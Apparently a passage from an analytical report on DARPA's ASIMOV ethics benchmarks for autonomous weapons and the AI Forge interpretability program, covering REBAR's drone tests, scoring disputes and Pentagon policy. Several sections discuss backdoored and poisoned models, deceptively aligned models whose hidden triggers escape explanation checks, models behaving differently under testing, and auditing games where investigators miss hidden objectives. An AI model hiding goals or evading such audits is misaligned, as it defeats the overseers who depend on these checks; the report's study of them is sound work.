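CoVar (2024) is developing a test system called GEARS. It represents a scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that both people and software can read. For the rocket launcher, the graph might link the truck to a market 50 meters away and to an order to avoid civilian areas. CoVar plans to calculate "ethical challenge ratings" from such graphs and calls this "a new mathematics of ethics".

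Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on a framework called RESPECT. A language model helps generate small changes that make a scenario ethically harder, and researchers observe how the system responds as the difficulty increases. This could reveal, for example, that a drone properly handles a scenario with three bystanders but not one with four.

UNSW and Arizona State University call their project Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems. Its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, told UNSW that international debate had remained general, whereas the project would evaluate whether particular systems are ethically ready for the battlefield.

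Neither CoVar nor the Saab team appears to have published test results by late October 2026. One reason may be that DARPA, in its solicitation, expected teams to need its permission to publish, although it later said the work would be public.

### REBAR: a drone that ignored bystanders

The main published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Kitware and other organizations. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the program, but its method closely follows the ASIMOV solicitation. It also uses the Falcon simulator, whose maker, Duality AI (2025), announced partnerships with Kitware and CoVar for ASIMOV.

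REBAR rates each condition in a scenario on a scale up to 100 and takes the lowest rating as the difficulty, so that success certifies a system only up to the least demanding condition. In an example about detecting vehicles, light rain is rated 20, slightly thicker fog 30, and the other conditions higher, so the difficulty is 20. This rule is cautious for certification but measures difficulty badly. By the same ratings, a scenario with the densest fog and no rain has a difficulty of only 10. The conditions in this example also affect what the drone can see, not what it should do.

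Each run then receives a score and a confidence value. The score is the lowest difficulty among the observables on which the system succeeded, apart from a few points of partial credit, and the confidence is the share on which it succeeded. Diller and colleagues give this example, with observables of difficulty 30, 80 and 50:

| Run | Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds on all three | 30 | 100% |
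| 2 | Fails the one of difficulty 30 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest test raised the score. Anyone who sees the score without the confidence could therefore prefer the worse system.

For their experiment, Diller and colleagues broke the five principles down into 135 observables. They tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. The 215 configurations differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the number and distance of civilians. The drone recognized objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in low-difficulty configurations. The researchers conclude that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

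The failure is unsurprising because none of the conditions the paper lists for engaging a target concerns bystanders. They cover detection confidence, views from several angles and consistent labels. The experiment is good evidence that REBAR can expose a missing safeguard, but it tested only one system, so it doesn't show whether the scores can distinguish good judgment from mediocre judgment. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown into observables takes a lot of expert labor and that a simulation can't test whether a physical off switch works.

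### Does the scale need an ethical theory?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is mainly an objection to the idea of an ethical machine, but testers can still count how often a drone marks a target beside a hospital.

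Ethical theories can also disagree about which decisions are hard, which is a more serious problem for the program. In case B, someone who judges actions only by their results has to compare the deaths from the attack with the deaths the rockets might cause, but someone who believes knowingly killing bystanders is always wrong will find the case easy.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much can depend on the weighting of ethical attributes. They work at UNSW and had Defense Department funding, though they don't name the program. In their invented example, an autonomous weapon has average scores of 15 for force protection (the military advantage of engaging) and 4 for proportionality in Scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in Scenario 2. A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for the weapon.

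| How the weights were set | Weight on force protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From how the scores vary | 0.54 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| By comparing that variation with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| By comparing the attributes with each other | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below about 0.46. Letting the data set the weights still involves a moral choice. Akay and colleagues reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they help little in choosing between scenarios and should count for less. That makes sense if the military must choose one of the scenarios, but if it can also decide not to attack, high casualties in every scenario are a strong reason not to.

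DARPA ties the benchmarks to military doctrine, rules of engagement and international humanitarian law, which researchers can list without settling any philosophical dispute. This works for clear rules, such as the protection of hospitals, but less well for proportionality, because the law leaves people to judge what is excessive.

Lockheed Martin's team scores law and ethics separately. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a number for legal compliance, where 0 means illegal and 1 means minimally legal. An optional letter marks ethical abilities beyond the law, such as A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians even at some sacrifice. In one of their examples, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. A drone that lawfully attacked at once might get a 1, while one that could wait for the convoy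 to move away might also earn an A. The method depends on ethical theory because the letters come from particular ethical traditions, but a commander who rejects those traditions can ignore the letters and still use the number, which a single combined score would not allow.

### Would a score become permission to deploy?

Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied unsuccessfully for a contract, feared that soldiers would say, "Well, I killed this guy because the computer told me to." Another rejected applicant objected that RTX, formerly Raytheon, would help define the ethics of weapons it might itself build. Asaro replied that military contractors do this anyway.

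Arkin and colleagues intend the score to help commanders deploy weapons with "justified confidence", so basing deployment on it would not be misuse. The danger is that people will take a score from one set of simulations as reassurance about other missions. As with Boeing's taxiing aircraft, even a perfect record in simulation would provide no evidence about conditions that nobody simulated.

Defenders point out that the program may also produce reasons not to deploy a system. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. REBAR's result was a warning against deployment. DARPA also planned for a government team to verify the benchmarks and for a separate group to advise on ethics and law. These checks address the contractors' conflict of interest better than overconfidence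 among users.

### The principles since 2025

Pentagon policy still appeared compatible with the program in 2025. According to Air University's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security*, an official said that new federal guidance fit the department's emphasis on innovation with rigorous safety and ethical standards.

The department's tone changed on 9 January 2026, when it issued three memoranda on AI (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the new strategy has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy requires AI service contracts to permit "any lawful use". The memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In a speech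 three days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly declared the days of "equitable AI" over (techdatorom, *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences from Military AI Development*, 2026), although "equitable" is one of the five principles.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* adds that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that in February the department also rejected Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

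Even so, the department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how ten military AI projects followed six tenets that the Pentagon developed from earlier ethical principles and issued in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The director of the review noted that the tenets are a memo, not a binding instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts and that 29 of 64 planned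 measures were incomplete.

There is no public sign that the policy changes ended ASIMOV, nor any announcement of a second phase. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the program's official page, gives neither its status nor any results. The original 24 months would end around late 2026. A greater threat to the program's influence is that nobody may require its tests. Testing for legal compliance is the part most likely to keep its support, because even under "any lawful use" the military still needs to know whether a use is lawful. Scores for equity, or for restraint beyond what the law requires, now have less official support.

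### Benchmarks of moral judgment in language models

Other researchers test moral judgment by giving language models written questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is the closest to ASIMOV because its questions, in 12 categories, come from military law and ethics. It tested 21 models and found systematic failures, and it recommends such tests before anyone uses a model in critical missions.

Google DeepMind has an unrelated set of robot benchmarks also called ASIMOV. Its first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), includes dilemmas from science fiction. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, reports that in the second version every major model broke at least 30 percent of the safety constraints when it had to consider a robot's physical limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since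 replaced.

Several recent benchmarks measure consistency, since researchers can do so without agreeing on the right answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models' verdicts on 100 scenarios and doesn't claim that any verdict is correct. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewords personal dilemmas from an online forum. Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded versions and agreed that all of them kept the same moral conflict, so a changed verdict would be hard to justify. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave eight models short moral scenarios from a set of 1,000 and added distractions such as irrelevant details. The distractions significantly changed the number of morally relevant features the models listed. Such changes don't prove that the models' decisions became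 worse. A model can also be perfectly consistent without judging well, for example by refusing every request.

These findings also matter for ASIMOV's own tools, because REBAR uses language models to turn written scenarios into simulations and to help calculate and explain their difficulty. An irrelevant detail that affects the language model could also affect the difficulty rating, though tables set by people limit this risk.

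ASIMOV's evaluators could check such ratings with a method from psychology, asking experienced officers to make each decision and report how difficult they found it. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a study that used this existing method to compare four AI models with people on moral trade-offs. If nearly all the officers found it harder to decide about a launcher with three civilians nearby than one with 200, a scale that ranked the two cases the other way would need correcting.

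## AI Forge: a security program that asks for interpretability research

AI Forge is a research program that aims to make advanced AI systems understandable, controllable and secure enough for military and intelligence work. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ASIMOV's tests require transparent algorithms, which can rule out large neural networks, whereas AI Forge seeks research from universities on how to understand those networks.

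DARPA announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, along with a report on research challenges and a request for information from universities (*AI Forge*, 2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

### How the partners chose the challenges

In January 2026, eight leading AI companies attended a workshop with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, along with other officials. According to DARPA, they reached a consensus on the most important challenges. DARPA does not name the companies, and its descriptions of the workshop mention no universities, although university teams will do the research.

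DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that followed, describes 15 challenges, five on each subject. Control means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, with people still able to correct them. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly when someone attacks it. One of the robustness challenges continues TrojAI's work. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet, so it wants models that remain reliable even if some of the data is poisoned.

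In *Frontier AI for National Security*, program manager Marge (2026) argues that the market won't solve these problems. AI companies have the computing power but concentrate on fast, useful products, while universities study a wider range of questions with much less computing power. The argument is convincing for needs that only the military has, such as working across levels of secrecy. It is weaker for interpretability in general, since companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft already publish research on it.

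### What an operator needs to know

DARPA wants "operational interpretability", which would let staff understand a model's reasoning, gauge its uncertainty and anticipate its failures during a mission. The Explainable AI program, by contrast, mostly gave users reasons for particular decisions.

Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a language model that reads shipping records and flags ships that may be smuggling weapons. The five interpretability challenges correspond roughly to these questions:

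| Challenge | What the analyst might ask |
|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | What inside the model made it flag this ship, and when will that mechanism fail? |
| Long failures in black-box systems | Which earlier step led to this mistake? |
| Automated interpretability | Does this computer-written explanation match what the model really does? |
| Interpretability of agents | Why did the system take this whole series of actions? |
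| Evaluation of AI for science | Can I rely on a result that no human expert is able to judge? |

DARPA set numerical targets for In the Moment and ASIMOV, but its report gives none for these challenges. The agency calls for rigorous benchmarks based on real missions and leaves researchers to develop them. For now, researchers can compare existing methods only with DARPA's descriptions of what it wants.

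### Finding causes inside a model

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. They may reveal that a certain feature inside the model was active when it flagged a ship, but the feature may have had no effect on the decision. To find causes, researchers can suppress the feature, run the model again and see whether its answer changes. Suppose they do this for 100 flagged ships:

| Feature | Ships for which it was active | Ships no longer flagged without it |
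|---|---|---|
| Registered in a certain country | 90 | 4 |
| Tracking device switched off | 70 | 61 |

The country of registration was active more often, but the model would have flagged nearly all the ships without it. The tracking device mattered far more. An analyst who knows this can predict that the model will probably miss many smugglers who leave their tracking devices on. DARPA wants operators to be able to make such predictions, even when a model is under stress or its internal logic shifts during use.

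Suppressing one feature at a time can miss a cause. If either of two features is enough to make the model flag a ship, suppressing just one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. Researchers then have to suppress features in combination, but there can be too many combinations to test. TrojAI's researchers used dictionaries of 16,384 features for each layer of a model, which allows more than 134 million pairs per layer. Suppressing a feature can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behavior may be misleading.

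Of the recent work on trojans, *LLM Forensics* (2026) comes closest to what DARPA describes, because its researchers could stop or cause a model's hidden behavior by changing the model's features. But they already knew the trigger and the behavior, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The analyst needs warning of failures that nobody has seen yet, probably in a much larger model. Comparing a suspect model with a clean one can reveal unknown behavior, but it gives only clues to the cause, which still need to be tested.

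### Tracing a failure from outside

An agency that uses a company's model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, and it may not discover a mistake until the system has taken hundreds of steps. DARPA wants tools that monitor such a system continuously, keep verifiable records of what it did, and identify the cause of a failure in a way that others can test.

One approach is to save the system's state after each step and rerun it from different points. Suppose an agent fails after 200 steps. Investigators restart it 100 times from its state after step 100, and it fails 8 times. When they do the same from step 150, it fails 85 times, so something between these steps made failure likely. By halving the interval each time, they can find the step with about 8 tests, or 800 reruns, whereas testing every step would take 20,000.

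This works well only if the risk rises sharply at one step, but DARPA also wants to trace failures that come from a gradual drift in behavior. To repeat a failure, investigators need a realistic copy of the agent's surroundings, since they can't unsend an email or undo a purchase. They can't repeat it at all if the company has since replaced the model.

Lack of access to a model's internals may be less of a handicap than it seems. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator found more hidden behaviors with the best prompting tools than with tools for reading internal activity. But those behaviors were stable habits that could reappear whenever the investigator asked another question, while a failure at the end of a long task may depend on a sequence of events that occurs only once.

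### Explanations that a computer writes

Experts can't analyze every decision of every model by hand, so DARPA also wants software that writes explanations for different kinds of users and works with text, images, sound and other sensor data. DARPA warns that such software could produce fluent but false explanations that make people trust a system too much. It therefore asks for continuous checks on the explanations.

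Researchers can check an explanation by testing whether it helps people predict the model's behavior. Suppose the model flags 20 percent of ships. A person who always predicts "not flagged" is right 80 percent of the time without knowing how the model works. An explanation is therefore informative if it raises the person's accuracy to 95 percent, but almost useless if accuracy only rises to 81 percent.

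Like the Brier score, this check is poor at exposing rare behavior. An explanation loses almost no accuracy by leaving out a rarely used trigger, so an explanation of a deceptively aligned model could easily pass the test without mentioning the trigger, which is the most important fact about the model.

AI investigators are the closest thing to automated interpretability in the auditing games. Even when Anthropic pooled the results of many investigators, they identified the hidden objective less than half the time. Such investigators are useful for generating suspicions, but an operator who relies on an explanation during a mission needs it to be right far more often. *AuditBench* also illustrates the danger DARPA describes, because its investigator accepted false confessions from models.

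### Agents and scientific results

An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses other software and stores notes for later. Suppose the shipping agent misreads a document on Monday and writes in its notes that a port is closed. On Thursday it ignores a suspicious ship because its stated destination is that port. An explanation of Thursday's decision might identify the note as the cause, but the analyst also needs to know why the agent wrote the note and which other decisions the note affected.

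DARPA wants methods that reconstruct an agent's internal state and how far ahead it is planning. It also suggests looking for behavioral "fingerprints" that identify common types of failure or link odd behavior to a particular part of the training. Minder and colleagues found similar traces in a model's internal activity and used them to recover the subject of its narrow training, though such traces mostly vanish when the training data is more varied. Probes like those in TrojAI can detect a known behavior as it happens, but they don't reveal a plan. An agent's written reasoning is much easier to read, but it may not describe what led to the action.

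The last challenge concerns AI systems that do scientific research better than the people who check it. Software can verify a formal proof step by step, but it has no comparable way to verify that a hypothesis is worth testing. DARPA proposes combining the judgments of human experts and automated judges, and testing whether the judges are reliable. For example, researchers could plant 50 errors in a set of papers and count how many a judge finds. A judge that finds 45 is good at catching errors that people know how to plant, but it may miss those that only a better scientist would recognize. This challenge is close to what alignment researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully evaluate.

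DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the home page of the program's portal, lists nine challenges for the second cycle. Only two, predicting emerging failures and establishing their causes, fall under interpretability. The evaluation of scientific results has moved to a new subject, AI assurance. The challenge titles suggest a narrower focus on failures, which operators most urgently need to understand. But a model that hides its goals may show no failure for investigators to trace until it acts on them, so its inner workings are worth studying even while it behaves well.

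### The request to universities and the first projects

DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) asked each American university for a single response of up to eight pages by 22 June 2026. Universities had to describe their expertise and computing facilities, rank the three subjects by interest, and state whether they could handle classified work and sign a subcontract within 30 days. DARPA used the request to find suitable universities, not to solicit proposals, for projects lasting up to a year and funded at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. DARPA's official program page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses.

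A call for proposals followed. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains that a university could submit one five-page proposal on one challenge, with a budget of up to $1.5 million. The program provides computing power and access to AI models separately. Riverside Research, which administers the program, passes the proposals to a governing council led by DARPA and NSF. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners, who have 12 months to produce results.

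The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces a Pentagon statement that lists AI Forge at $40 million but gives no time period. That would fund 26 projects at the first cycle's limit. In late August 2026, after the first call had closed, the portal listed no active projects or published outcomes. AI Forge had by then produced a list of challenges, which is evidence of what the agencies and companies want, but not that anyone can build it.

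### Who sets the agenda, and who can publish

Some people in the alignment community have welcomed AI Forge as a way to bring alignment research into government and military use. University researchers could also gain access to models and computing power they can't afford. DARPA's report discusses some of the field's concerns, such as models that behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

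AI Forge has drawn little public criticism, but it raises familiar questions about military funding of science. The agencies and companies chose the problems before the universities joined. Companies also supply models and computing power for research that may expose weaknesses in their own products. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. If an interpretability tool reveals a serious flaw, that might be a reason to delay adoption, so whether the program publishes such findings will be a good test of its independence.

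In The Cipher Brief's *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy*, NSF's Erwin Gianchandani defends letting military and intelligence needs help drive research, saying "it's okay for those use cases to come from" defense and intelligence agencies. He has a point about interpretability, because a method that explains why a model flagged a ship might also explain why one rejected a loan. The agencies' influence is more concerning if researchers have few other sources of money. The same article reports that the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion.

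DARPA gave some reason to fear secrecy in its first request, where it asked about classified work and cited publication restrictions as an example of contract terms that can delay a university's signature. The rules for the first projects are more reassuring because they require all the work to be fundamental research, which in American policy means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. According to GovSignals, teams should also release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. But Marge also lists "operationally-relevant data" among the program's resources. If a team tests its method on data it can't release, outsiders will have the method but won't be able to repeat the test.

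The rules also limit who can do the research. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and its leaders must be U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers without permanent residency need approval to take part. Independent alignment organizations can't lead a project, though a university may be able to hire one as a subcontractor or consultant.
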